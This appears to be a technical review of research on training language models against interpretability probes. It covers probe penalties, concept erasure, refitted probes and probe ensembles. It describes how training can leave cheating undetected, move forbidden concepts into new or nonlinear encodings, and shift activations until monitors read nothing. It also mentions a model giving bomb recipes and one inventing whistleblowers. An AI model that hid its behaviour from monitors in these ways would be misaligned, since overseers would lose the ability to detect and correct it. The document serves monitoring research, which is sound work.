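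The ratio also depends on the baseline. At b = 0.2, the model cheats on 53% of answers, the same as before training, but the share of cheats detected has dropped from 94% to 57%. Compared with the starting model, the developers have lost interpretability without reducing cheating. But if they had trained on the task with no penalty, cheating would have reached 89%. Compared with that outcome, the penalty prevents a great deal of cheating but raises undetected cheats from 5% of answers to 23%. Whether the penalty makes things better or worse than training without it depends on what developers would do with the cheats they caught.

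A commenter on the post proposed a baseline in which developers keep the tool out of training and discard every model it catches. Suppose, for example, that 60% of models are misaligned and caught, 10% are misaligned and missed, and 30% are aligned. Misaligned models make up 10/40, or 25%, of those the developers keep. Training on the tool is safer only if it leaves fewer than 25% of models misaligned and undetected. williawa, who wrote the post, objected that the ratio describes how training changes a single model that sometimes misbehaves. The commenter's comparison is closer to the choice a developer faces, but williawa's ratio is more useful for choosing between training methods.

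### New encodings fall outside the example

The example treats the three kinds of answer as separate, but a real network produces them all with the same weights. Detected and undetected cheats may both depend on recognising that the tests can be fooled. If so, training that suppresses detected cheats would probably suppress undetected ones to some extent too, and the example is too pessimistic.

The example understates the risk from new encodings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that under this kind of KL penalty, an answer with zero starting probability can never gain any. This restriction matters little for text, because language models give almost any wording some small probability. But the example also assumes that the probe detects the same answers throughout training. As the weights change, the model can write the same cheating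 code with activations that the probe misses.

That change doesn't increase the KL penalty, which compares only the text. Suppose the model's internal encoding of all 16 detected cheats changed so that the probe missed them, but the text stayed the same. Each would then get a reward of 1.0 instead of 0.5. At b = 0.2, cheating would rise to 89% of answers, the same as with no probe penalty, and the probe would detect none of it.

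## Where does a concept go when one direction is forbidden?

In the example with 32 answers, an undetected cheat needed some starting share before training could strengthen it. Fel and colleagues use a very small network to show that a new internal encoding of a forbidden concept, by contrast, can grow from nothing, starting with the first training step. When they look for the same effect in an image model, the concept sometimes moves to a new direction, sometimes fades from the layer, and sometimes stays in a form that linear probes can't read.

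### A two-layer network

The small network predicts a number y from several input features. The developers are happy for it to use most of these, which are called the core features. Another feature, u, is the unwanted concept.

An encoder matrix W turns the input x into an activation z = Wx. A projection P then deletes one direction from z, leaving h = Pz, and a linear head with weights w computes the prediction ŷ = w·h. (Here w belongs to the network, not to a probe.) Fel and colleagues first train the network without the projection until it uses u. They then insert P to delete the direction that encodes u, and keep training W and w with P fixed. This corresponds to an infinitely heavy penalty on activations along that direction, because nothing along it reaches the head.

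Each feature has its own column in W, which is the vector that the encoder adds to z for each unit of that feature. Call u's column W_u. If training changes W_u by a small vector d, the prediction changes by u(Pw)·d, where Pw is the part of the head's weights that lies outside the deleted direction. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)² and the error δ = ŷ − y, the average loss then changes by E[δu] (Pw)·d, where E means the average over the data. Gradient descent moves W_u in the direction that lowers this fastest:

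dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δu]

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The right-hand side always points along Pw, which has no component in the deleted direction. The old encoding therefore gets no gradient and doesn't change, while a new encoding grows along Pw.

The starting speed depends on E[δu]. Let β be the weight that the best linear predictor gives to u, which measures how useful the concept is for the task. Before the projection, the trained network already predicts as well as it can, so E[δu] is zero. The projection removes the term βu from the prediction. If u has a variance of 1 and is independent of the core features, E[δu] drops to −β, and the equation becomes

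dW_u/dt = β Pw

The new encoding therefore starts to grow at rate ‖Pw‖β, where ‖Pw‖ is the length of Pw. The head also reads the new encoding through Pw, so the weight of u in the prediction grows at rate ‖Pw‖²β.

For example, suppose y = 3c + 2u, where c is the only core feature. The encoder writes c into the first entry of the activation and u into the second, and the head's weights are (3, 2). The projection sets the second entry to zero, so Pw = (3, 0) and β = 2. With a step size of 0.01, training goes as follows.

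| | Encoder's column for u | Weight of u in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the projection | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Just after it | (0, 1) | 0 |
| After 1 step | (0.06, 1) | 0.18 |
| After 2 steps | (0.11, 1) | 0.34 |
| After 8 steps | (0.35, 1) | 1.07 |

After eight steps, the network has regained more than half of its old reliance on u. The second entry of the column is still 1, but it no longer has any effect.

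### Why the growth starts at once

The new encoding can start growing from zero because its growth rate doesn't depend on its size. The rate is the product of two quantities that are already large when the projection begins. The error contains u as soon as the prediction loses it, and Pw can't be close to zero in a useful network because the head reads the core features through it.

An exception is a head that reads only the deleted direction. Pw is then zero, so the encoder gets no gradient, as in the earlier two-number example when the later layers ignored y. Such a head could not read the core features either, so this case is unlikely in a network that performs its task well.

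The drawback of sharing Pw is that u now occupies a direction that also carries core features. In the table's example, the first entry of the activation changes from c to c + 0.35u. Deleting the new encoding of u will also delete part of c.

The calculation assumes that the concept initially had its own direction. A two-layer linear network trained from small random weights usually maps all the features onto one direction, so Fel and colleagues start with an encoder that already separates them, as a stand-in for a pretrained model. They also find that an imprecise projection, which leaves some of u in place, changes where the regrowth starts but hardly affects its speed.

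If training continues to convergence, the network returns to its original reliance on u. Stopping early can preserve some of the benefit when the core features partly predict u, because the network then recovers much of its lost performance by relying more on those features. In Fel and colleagues' simplified calculation, when u has a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of core features, stopping at the best moment leaves 2% of the added loss and reliance on u at 53% of its original value. If u is independent of the core features, recovering the same amount of performance brings reliance back to 86%.

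### Residual networks

Most large models, including language models, are residual networks, in which a series of blocks each add their output to a running vector. Suppose developers delete a direction from that vector after one of the middle blocks. The gradient travels back along the running vector and pushes every earlier block to write the concept into directions that the later blocks still read. Any block before the deletion can therefore rebuild the concept, whereas the two-layer network had only one encoder that could do so.

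The old encoding is also less fixed, because only the last block before the projection gets no gradient on the component of its output weights along the deleted direction. Earlier blocks can keep writing the concept along that direction, because the blocks in between can read it and copy it to other directions before the projection deletes it. Blocks after the projection can write along the deleted direction again, and in a language model, attention can bring the concept in from another token.

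Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one block before the projection and one after it. The best possible accuracy on its task was 79%, or 61% without the unwanted feature. Within 100 steps of the projection, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly from the projected activations. The network's accuracy also returned to 79%, which it could reach only by using the feature. The result was the same in all five runs.

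### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on the background. Its images show birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. A network can't learn from these labels whether to use the bird or the background, because a classifier that uses only the background gets every training image right.

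The test images show each kind of bird on both backgrounds, which gives four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, typically one where the bird and background don't match. The researchers put a small classifier on top of DINOv2, an image model that Meta had trained without labels, and trained all the weights of both on the task. To find the background's direction v, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences between the two activations.

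The penalties apply to the classifier's reliance on the background, not to the background's presence in the activations. The simplest is the squared slope of the classifier's score along v, which is (w·v)² for a linear classifier with weights w. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the activation's position along v before squaring. Shuffle swaps that position with another image's and penalises the change in the score.

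Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. With the penalties at DINOv2's last layer, it ranged from 93% to 97.7%. In these runs, the researchers recomputed v from the same 64 birds every 100 steps.

In separate runs, they kept penalising the original v throughout. Worst-group accuracy still rose, but the background's direction, re-measured during training, moved steadily away from v, whereas it had barely moved in training without a penalty. The classifier became insensitive to the original direction while the encoder represented the background along another, as in the small network.

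The drift alone doesn't prove that the classifier used the new direction. Better evidence comes from runs with the Gradient × Input penalty that held v fixed for 5,000 steps at a time. Between updates to v, the classifier's reliance on the background's current direction increased again. The fixed penalty helped, but its effect could fade with further training.

A control experiment supports the view that the encoder causes the drift. When Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the classifier on top, the representation of the background couldn't move. Every penalty then brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original probe worked as well as before.

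The theory also predicts that the rebuilt background will share directions with the birds. The cosine between the background and bird directions measures this overlap, with 0 meaning perpendicular and 1 meaning identical. In runs that repeatedly erased the background at the last layer, the cosine rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older type of image model. It stayed below 0.1 in the sycophancy experiment, so the overlap isn't universal.

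### Forbidding the wrong direction

If developers forbid the wrong direction, a concept doesn't have to move. The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation.

Suppose an activation is (u + n, n), where u is the concept and n is unrelated variation of the same size. Changing u moves only the first entry, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0). The best linear probe, with direction (1, −1), subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels n and leaves exactly u. Deleting (1, −1) from the activation leaves both entries equal to u/2 + n, so another probe can still partly recover u. Deleting (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which contains no information about u.

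The same thing happened in Fel and colleagues' small residual network. When they deleted the best linear probe's direction, a new linear probe could still read the feature perfectly, and the network's accuracy stayed at 79%. On Waterbirds with a frozen DINOv2, penalising an ordinary probe's direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 80%, while penalising the average difference between backgrounds gave about 90% at the same penalty strengths. A developer who bans a good detector's direction may therefore leave much of the concept in place.

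### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids this mistake. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that a concept is impossible to predict from an activation with a linear classifier if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. "Impossible to predict" here means that no linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same output. The result holds for every convex loss, including the usual losses for training probes.

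One half of the proof shows that if the loss is convex and the classes have the same average activation, a constant output does at least as well as any linear classifier. Because the loss is convex, replacing all of a class's scores with their average can't raise the average loss. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score at the class's average activation, so when the classes share that average, the replacement gives every example the same score.

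LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first rescales them so that they vary equally and independently in all directions, then deletes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, it deletes at most one direction. Given (u + n, n), it subtracts the probe's estimate of u from the first entry, which leaves (n, n). Deleting (1, 0) outright also removes u, but it needlessly removes the n in the first entry.

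The guarantee covers the examples used to fit LEACE, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't automatically extend to new ones. It also doesn't force every linear probe's AUROC to 0.5. Suppose a probe scores three images of water at 1, 1 and −2, and three images of land at 0, 0 and 0. Both groups average zero, but the water image scores higher in six of the nine water-land pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

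He and colleagues study another gap, which appears when the concept correlates with the task. Suppose the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept is whether the patient has a chest tube. 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. If a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without, so an eraser could equalise the averages by subtracting 0.6 from the score of every patient with a tube. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube would then score 0.4 and the others 1, so the diagnosis and the score together would reveal exactly who has a tube.

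He et al. prove that when a binary task and a binary concept are correlated, no eraser can hide the concept from linear probes both overall and within each task class without also removing the linear signal for the task. In their tests on photographs of faces, concepts remained readable within task classes after erasure with LEACE in all four image models.

This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier then predicted each person's profession from these representations. The gap between its accuracy for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the same erased representations. LEACE had equalised the average representations of women and men overall but not within each profession, which probably left the retrained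 classifier some gender differences to use.

### What nonlinear probes can still read

Making the averages equal also doesn't remove nonlinear information. In the earlier example, where a concept is present when two entries have the same sign, the average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present. LEACE would therefore leave the activations unchanged, and any nonlinear probe would give the same readings as before.

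Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient descent could "circumvent" a linear constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way. Fel and colleagues give a partial answer. They applied LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2, an intermediate layer, and trained the whole network on Waterbirds. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within the next two layers, both kinds of linear probe could read the background again.

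The average activations for land and water were equal at block 9, as LEACE requires, but the two classes' activations still spread in different directions around those averages. Later layers converted this difference back into a linear form. At the same block, the reliance penalties gave higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE, up to 93.8%, and kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.98 or above.

An ordinary network may contain a nonlinear form of the feature before training, so the experiment doesn't show that training created it. When Fel and colleagues deleted the feature's linear direction from a small, untrained residual network with random weights, a nonlinear probe could still read the feature very accurately. A linear head can't use information in this form, but a later nonlinear block can learn to, and repeatedly refitting the erased direction can encourage it to do so.

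Developers might respond by erasing the concept at every layer, so that no later layer can pass it on in linear form. Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech in several language models. The erasure raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relied on this information much as BERT did. But the researchers didn't train the models further, so the test can't show whether gradient descent would have found a way around the erasure.

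Erasing the nonlinear forms as well is much harder. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues could stop a specific type of nonlinear classifier from predicting a concept, but other types could still predict it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that later nonlinear methods still offer limited guarantees of complete erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arise. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message.

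### Telling the outcomes apart

When the original probe stops working, Fel and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Each produces a different pattern across the monitoring levels described earlier.

| Outcome | Refitted linear probe, same layer | Refitted nonlinear probe, same layer | Linear probe at a later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept moved to another direction | Works | Works | Usually works |
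| Concept kept only in nonlinear form | Fails | Works | Works if a layer in between converts it |
| Concept erased from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the concept arrives by another route |

A refitted linear probe therefore picks out a concept that has moved, and a refitted nonlinear probe separates the other two outcomes.

The clearest case of erasure came from the Gradient × Input penalty at DINOv2's last layer. The penalty multiplies the classifier's slope along v by the activation's position along v, so training can reduce it by shrinking either factor. Here training shrank the position, and the average activations for land and water backgrounds nearly coincided within each type of bird. When the researchers blocked the gradient through the position, the background remained readable, so the form of the penalty influenced whether the network erased the concept or just stopped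 using it.

Much of the information survived in some of these runs. In one set, the original probe fell to near chance, but refitted linear and nonlinear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. With the same penalty, the background remained linearly readable in ResNet-50 throughout, so the outcome depends on the network as well as the penalty.

Failure of a nonlinear probe is also weaker evidence than success, because a larger probe or one trained on more examples might still find the concept. Fel and colleagues have a reasonable answer for the last layer. Only a small classifier uses that layer's output, and their probe is more powerful, so if the probe can't find the background, the classifier probably can't use it either. The argument is weaker at a middle layer, where the rest of the network may be able to decode things that a small probe can't.

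The original probe can also keep working after the network has stopped relying on the concept. With the simplest penalty at DINOv2's last layer, the probe's AUROC for the background stayed near 1.0 while the classifier's worst-group accuracy rose above 90%. As with gender in the CV-screening models, the change was visible only in the classifier's answers.

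## Does refitting the probe during training help?

If training penalizes only one fixed direction, the network can still represent the concept along another. Developers can refit the probe during training so that the penalty follows the concept. In 2018, researchers tried a version of this to keep demographic information out of text classifiers, but a new classifier could still find the information afterwards.

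### An adversary that keeps learning

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to classify tweets, for example by sentiment, and tried to stop them from encoding the writer's race, gender or age. Alongside each network, they trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the network's encoding of each tweet. The adversary was in effect a probe that was refitted throughout training. Its weights were updated to improve its predictions, while the encoder received the same gradient with its sign reversed, which pushed it to make those predictions worse.

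By the end of training, the adversary predicted the attribute about as well as guessing would. But when Elazar and Goldberg held the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on its encodings, the new classifier predicted the attribute well above chance. They also tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's gradient, and several adversaries at once. These changes reduced how much the encodings leaked in some cases, but none reliably removed the leak.

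An adversary can fail in this way because it lags behind the encoder. Suppose the attribute adds (1, 0) to the encoding and the adversary reads that direction. If the encoder moves the attribute to (0, 1), the adversary's score no longer depends on it. By the time the adversary has turned towards (0, 1), the encoder has moved the attribute again. As long as the encoder stays about a quarter turn ahead, the adversary does no better than guessing, even though a new classifier trained to convergence on a fixed encoder would find the attribute easily.

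Elazar and Goldberg counted the leftover information as a failure because they wanted to remove the attribute. A developer who plans to audit a model after training may welcome the same result, as long as the behaviour has improved.

### Frozen and updated probes in language models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is the most direct test on language models. Its frozen probes failed because all the activations shifted together. The experiments needed models that misbehave. For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

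At each step, the model answered eight prompts meant to bring out the unwanted behaviour and eight ordinary ones. The loss was the average token penalty, max(0, 1 + s), plus β times the KL penalty on harmless exchanges, with β set to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The loss had no other terms, so training rewarded neither good answers nor harmful ones. The runs were short (50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty) and changed only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights.

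After each step, the researchers either left the probe frozen, continued training it from its current weights, or discarded it and fitted a new one. Both kinds of refitting reused the original labelled texts, so nobody had to label new answers. For harmfulness, these texts were 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. The researchers ran the changed model on them and trained the probe to separate the new activations.

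Besides single linear probes, the experiments used groups of probes that flag a token if any probe in the group fires. The main group had 16 probes, all reading nonlinear features of the same layer.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, gives this score from 0 to 1 based on how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The table shows the scores on another 40 harmful requests, which were not used to choose when to stop training.

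| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

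Refitting made far more difference than the type of probe. For comparison, the researchers tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. With 750 pairs, DPO brought the score to 0.15 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama.

Refitting the probe defeats the shift. Suppose harmful text scores 2 and harmless text −2, so a harmful token receives a penalty of 3. If the model lowers every score by 3, harmful text scores −1 and harmless text −5, and a frozen probe gives no penalty. A refitted probe moves its boundary back to the midpoint between the two groups, so harmful text scores 2 again and the penalty returns to 3. The model can lower the penalty only by making the activations behind its own answers more like those for harmless text. Later layers compute the model's words from these activations, so the words will probably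 change too.

### Honesty under pressure

Libon and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked plainly with what it says under pressure to say something else. In one item, the user demands a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen3-14B wrote the article and invented whistleblowers to support it. After training against updated probes, the model replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

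The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. General abilities stayed close to the original model's. The honesty figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best training step using the same 100 prompts they report results on. With only 100 prompts, each share also has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the ranking of the three types of probe is uncertain, though the improvement over the original model is clearer.

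### What a new probe could still read

After training with updated probes, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes from scratch. These detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original models. New probes did equally well on the models trained against frozen probes, so they could still detect each concept whether or not the behaviour had improved.

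During training, the updated linear probe turned by up to about 90 degrees from its starting direction, so its final direction can have almost nothing in common with the first. When Fel and colleagues later repeated the harmfulness experiment, the original probe became much less accurate even when training used refitted ones. Developers who train with refitted probes therefore need to replace their old monitor.

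The high AUROCs are also limited evidence that a probe can catch the trained model's own remaining misbehaviour. The main harmfulness test used answers from a public dataset, so it shows only that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text when reading. In one example, the model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

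The new honesty probes did much worse on the MASK prompts, which cover the kind of lying the experiment set out to reduce, than on the data used to fit them. Training explains little of this weakness, because the AUROC on MASK was only 0.73 for the original model, compared with 0.72 after training with one probe and 0.69 after training with 16.

### What replaced the harmful answers

A probe penalty does not specify what a good answer is, and the models learned several ways to avoid harmful text without refusing. At the chosen training steps, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. Some answers reinterpreted the request, such as one that gave a recipe for chicken fajitas instead of instructions for a bomb. Others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, such as a hacking program with a placeholder where the code should be.

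Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken. When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, one model began a numbered list and counted past 60 without writing an item. A low harmfulness score can therefore result from broken text as well as from better judgement. This happened mostly on harmful requests, since the models still answered at least 94% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The honesty runs didn't produce broken text.

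The new behaviour resisted some attacks, including one that forces the answer to begin "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:". Under this attack, the ordinary safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.59 for harmfulness, compared with 0.14 for the model trained with one updated probe and 0.07 for the one trained with 16. Removing the refusal direction raised the ordinary model's score on direct requests from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. These models hardly ever refused explicitly, so there was little refusal behaviour to remove.

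Libon and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama's stayed at about 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that the further training overrode the small adapter that held the safety behaviour. The original tendency to comply was easy to restore, so a developer who trains against probes early could lose the benefit in a later, unrelated stage of training.

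### Using several probes at once

Developers might avoid refitting by training against several different probes, so that a change that evades one still triggers another. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. They fitted ten linear probes on different sets of 500 examples and kept them fixed during training. The probes' directions differed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25.

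One method used the probes to choose training data. The model generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and DPO then made the reply with the lowest probe score more probable relative to the one with the highest. A comparison run used an ordinary text classifier to choose the replies. The other method trained the model to predict toxic comments, which imitates training on unfiltered internet text. It added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, with gradients passing through the probe. When it used ten probes, it applied them in turn.

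The table shows the results. Before training, about 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic. Held-out probes are ones that Wehner and Fritz fitted on the original model and did not use during training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
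| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Training with ten probes didn't improve the behaviour more than training with one. With DPO, ten probes left toxicity easier to detect, but a single refitted probe already detected it well after training with one. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can refit a probe afterwards. The penalty on toxic comments made little difference with any number of probes, perhaps because the main task was to predict toxic text. The three-point improvement amounts to three replies out of 100.

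The run that used a text classifier instead of a probe reduced readability the most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This is possible, but DPO trains only on the finished pairs of replies, so any such effect would have to come through the text. The difference may also be noise, because each condition had a single run and the less toxic models produced few toxic replies to test a probe on. Still, the result suggests that training on outputs alone can make a concept harder for a probe to read.

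### The case against refitting

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says he is more concerned about refitted probes than frozen ones. If training defeats a frozen probe, developers can probably fit another one afterwards. If they refit the probe every 100 steps or so, training may produce a model whose representations are hard to read with any probe, which could break other interpretability tools too. Nanda concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

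A commenter objected that this doesn't follow. A model that has already moved a concept to a new linear direction may well do so again after a refit, but that doesn't make it more likely to switch to a form that linear probes can't read. The reply was that repeated refitting puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable". A frozen probe penalises one direction, so the model can avoid the penalty by moving the concept to any other. If the probe keeps finding the concept's current direction, the model can lower the penalty for good only by dropping the concept or encoding it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

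Fel and colleagues produced the nonlinear outcome in a version of their small residual network with six core features and one unwanted feature, u. This time they refitted the deleted direction every K training steps. The best possible accuracy was 80.6%, or 65.2% without u.

The measure of readability is R², the share of the variation in u that a probe can predict. When refits were at least 20 steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between them, and a linear probe reached an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. Deleting the rebuilt direction reduced accuracy to about 50%, because the new encoding shared directions with the core features.

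With refits every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe's R² for u never exceeded 0.014, so a developer checking with linear probes would have concluded that u was gone. But a nonlinear probe reached 0.99, and accuracy after a fresh deletion stayed at 80%, which the network could reach only by using u.

The exact interval doesn't hold for every setup. In a separate set of five runs with slightly different data, Fel and colleagues refitted the probe every 20 steps. The encoding was mostly linear for the first 500 steps, but by about step 700 it had become nonlinear. Late in training, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.12 to 0.27 just before each refit, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.95 or more.

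### Why frequent refits favour a nonlinear encoding

As in the untrained residual network, a nonlinear form of the unwanted feature exists before anyone refits the probe. A common kind of network unit outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose its inputs are a core feature c and the unwanted feature u. When c is 2, changing u from −1 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 3. When c is −2, the output is zero either way. On average, the change in u raises the output by 1, and deleting the linear direction removes roughly this average effect. The remaining effect is +1 when c is 2 and −1 when c is −2. A linear probe can't use a signal whose sign depends on c, but a later nonlinear block that also reads c can correct the sign.

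The nonlinear encoding grows slowly at first. It is weak and the later block cannot yet decode it, so improving either the encoding or the decoding alone hardly reduces the loss. A linear encoding starts to regrow immediately, as it did in the two-layer network, but each refit resets it to zero and does not affect the nonlinear one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the interval between refits matters. Suppose the linear encoding recovers a tenth of the information still missing at each step after a refit. On average, 65% of the information is missing with refits every 10 steps, 44% with refits every 20 and 10% with refits every 100. The network gains more from developing another encoding when more information is missing, so frequent refits keep that reward high.

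The network also needs a way to decode the nonlinear encoding. When Fel and colleagues removed the later block, leaving only a linear output, and refitted the probe every 20 steps, the network never became immune to the deletion, and its accuracy fell to chance because each refit also removed part of the core features. Language models have nonlinear blocks after every layer except the last, so they could in principle decode such an encoding.

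### Birds again, with different intervals

Frequent refits had the opposite effect on Waterbirds, a task in which an image classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. Fel and colleagues used the Gradient × Input penalty to discourage reliance on the background at DINOv2's last layer. They refitted the background's direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps, with ten runs per interval.

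With refits every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refit and stayed there, and the classifier relied less on the background with each interval. With longer intervals, that reliance grew back between refits, the temporary drop in accuracy after each refit was larger, and improvement took longer. The researchers conclude that the direction must be refitted faster than the network can re-encode the concept. The speed of re-encoding depends on the learning rate and on how much the penalty lowers task performance.

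### How the findings fit together

The results differ mainly because only some of the tasks need the concept. The small network can't exceed 65% accuracy without u, so after every refit it still makes errors that it can correct only by using u. The Waterbirds classifier can label every training image from the bird alone, so once refitting stops it from using the background, it can reduce its errors just as well by learning about birds. Libon and colleagues' objective never rewards harmful or dishonest answers, so once refitting removes the benefit of the shift, training on the task doesn't move the model back towards them. This fits Nanda's condition for when a constraint holds.

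Another difference is that deleting a direction removes all linear information about the concept at that layer, while Libon and colleagues' penalty applies to the model's answers and disappears once a token's score reaches −1. A model can satisfy the penalty by writing less harmful text while still recognising harmful text that it reads, and the results from the new probes are close to this.

A penalty on reliance requires even less. In the sycophancy experiment, Fel and colleagues refitted the penalised direction every 10 steps for 975 steps, blending each new direction with the old one. Sycophancy stayed linearly readable throughout, so frequent refitting alone is not enough to make a concept unreadable.

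Training time may also matter. The five small networks took 600 to 800 steps to switch to a nonlinear encoding, while Libon and colleagues' runs lasted at most 50 steps. Steps in such different models aren't directly comparable, but an encoding that grows slowly has less time to develop in a short run. When Fel and colleagues extended the harmfulness training on Mistral to 400 updates, new linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04. This is some evidence against Nanda's worry, though by then the cut-off on activation size had excluded many tokens from the penalty.

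None of these language-model experiments combines a refitted probe with a task that the model can't do well without the forbidden concept. The small network's results suggest that refitting is most likely to hide a behaviour from linear probes on such tasks. Fel and colleagues propose a behavioural check that deletes the concept's current linear direction and compares the network's accuracy with the best it could achieve without the concept. If accuracy stays above that level, the network is still using the concept in some other form. They could calculate the level for the small network because they had generated its data, but a developer would have to estimate it for a language model.

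## Does it matter whether gradients pass through the probe?

Libon and colleagues passed gradients through the probe. Developers can instead use the probe's score only as a reward. The model then learns which answers score badly, but not how to change the activations behind them. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists as an open question how much harder this makes it to break a probe. In later experiments at Goodfire, the original probe kept working much better under this kind of training.

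### Two ways to lower an average score

Suppose a model with weights θ writes the answer y with probability π(y), and the probe gives that answer the score s(y). The average score, summed over all possible answers, is

S = Σ π(y)·s(y)

Both factors depend on θ, because the weights determine how likely each answer is and also the activations that the probe reads. The product rule therefore gives

∇S = Σ s(y)·∇π(y) + Σ π(y)·∇s(y)

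Since ∇π = π·∇log π, both sums are averages over the answers that the model writes:

∇S = E[s·∇log π] + E[∇s]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this result for any average in which the parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity being averaged. Fel and colleagues apply it to probes.

The sampling term, E[s·∇log π], makes high-scoring answers rarer but does not directly change the score of any particular answer. The activation term, E[∇s], lowers the score of a given answer by changing the activations behind it. For a linear probe, it moves those activations in the direction opposite to w.

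A developer who uses the score only as a reward treats s as a fixed number during each update. The gradient of s is then zero, so only the sampling term remains. This term doesn't require a differentiable score, so the score could come from a person who inspects the activations. However, Schulman and colleagues note that estimates of the sampling term tend to be noisier.

### The two terms in a small example

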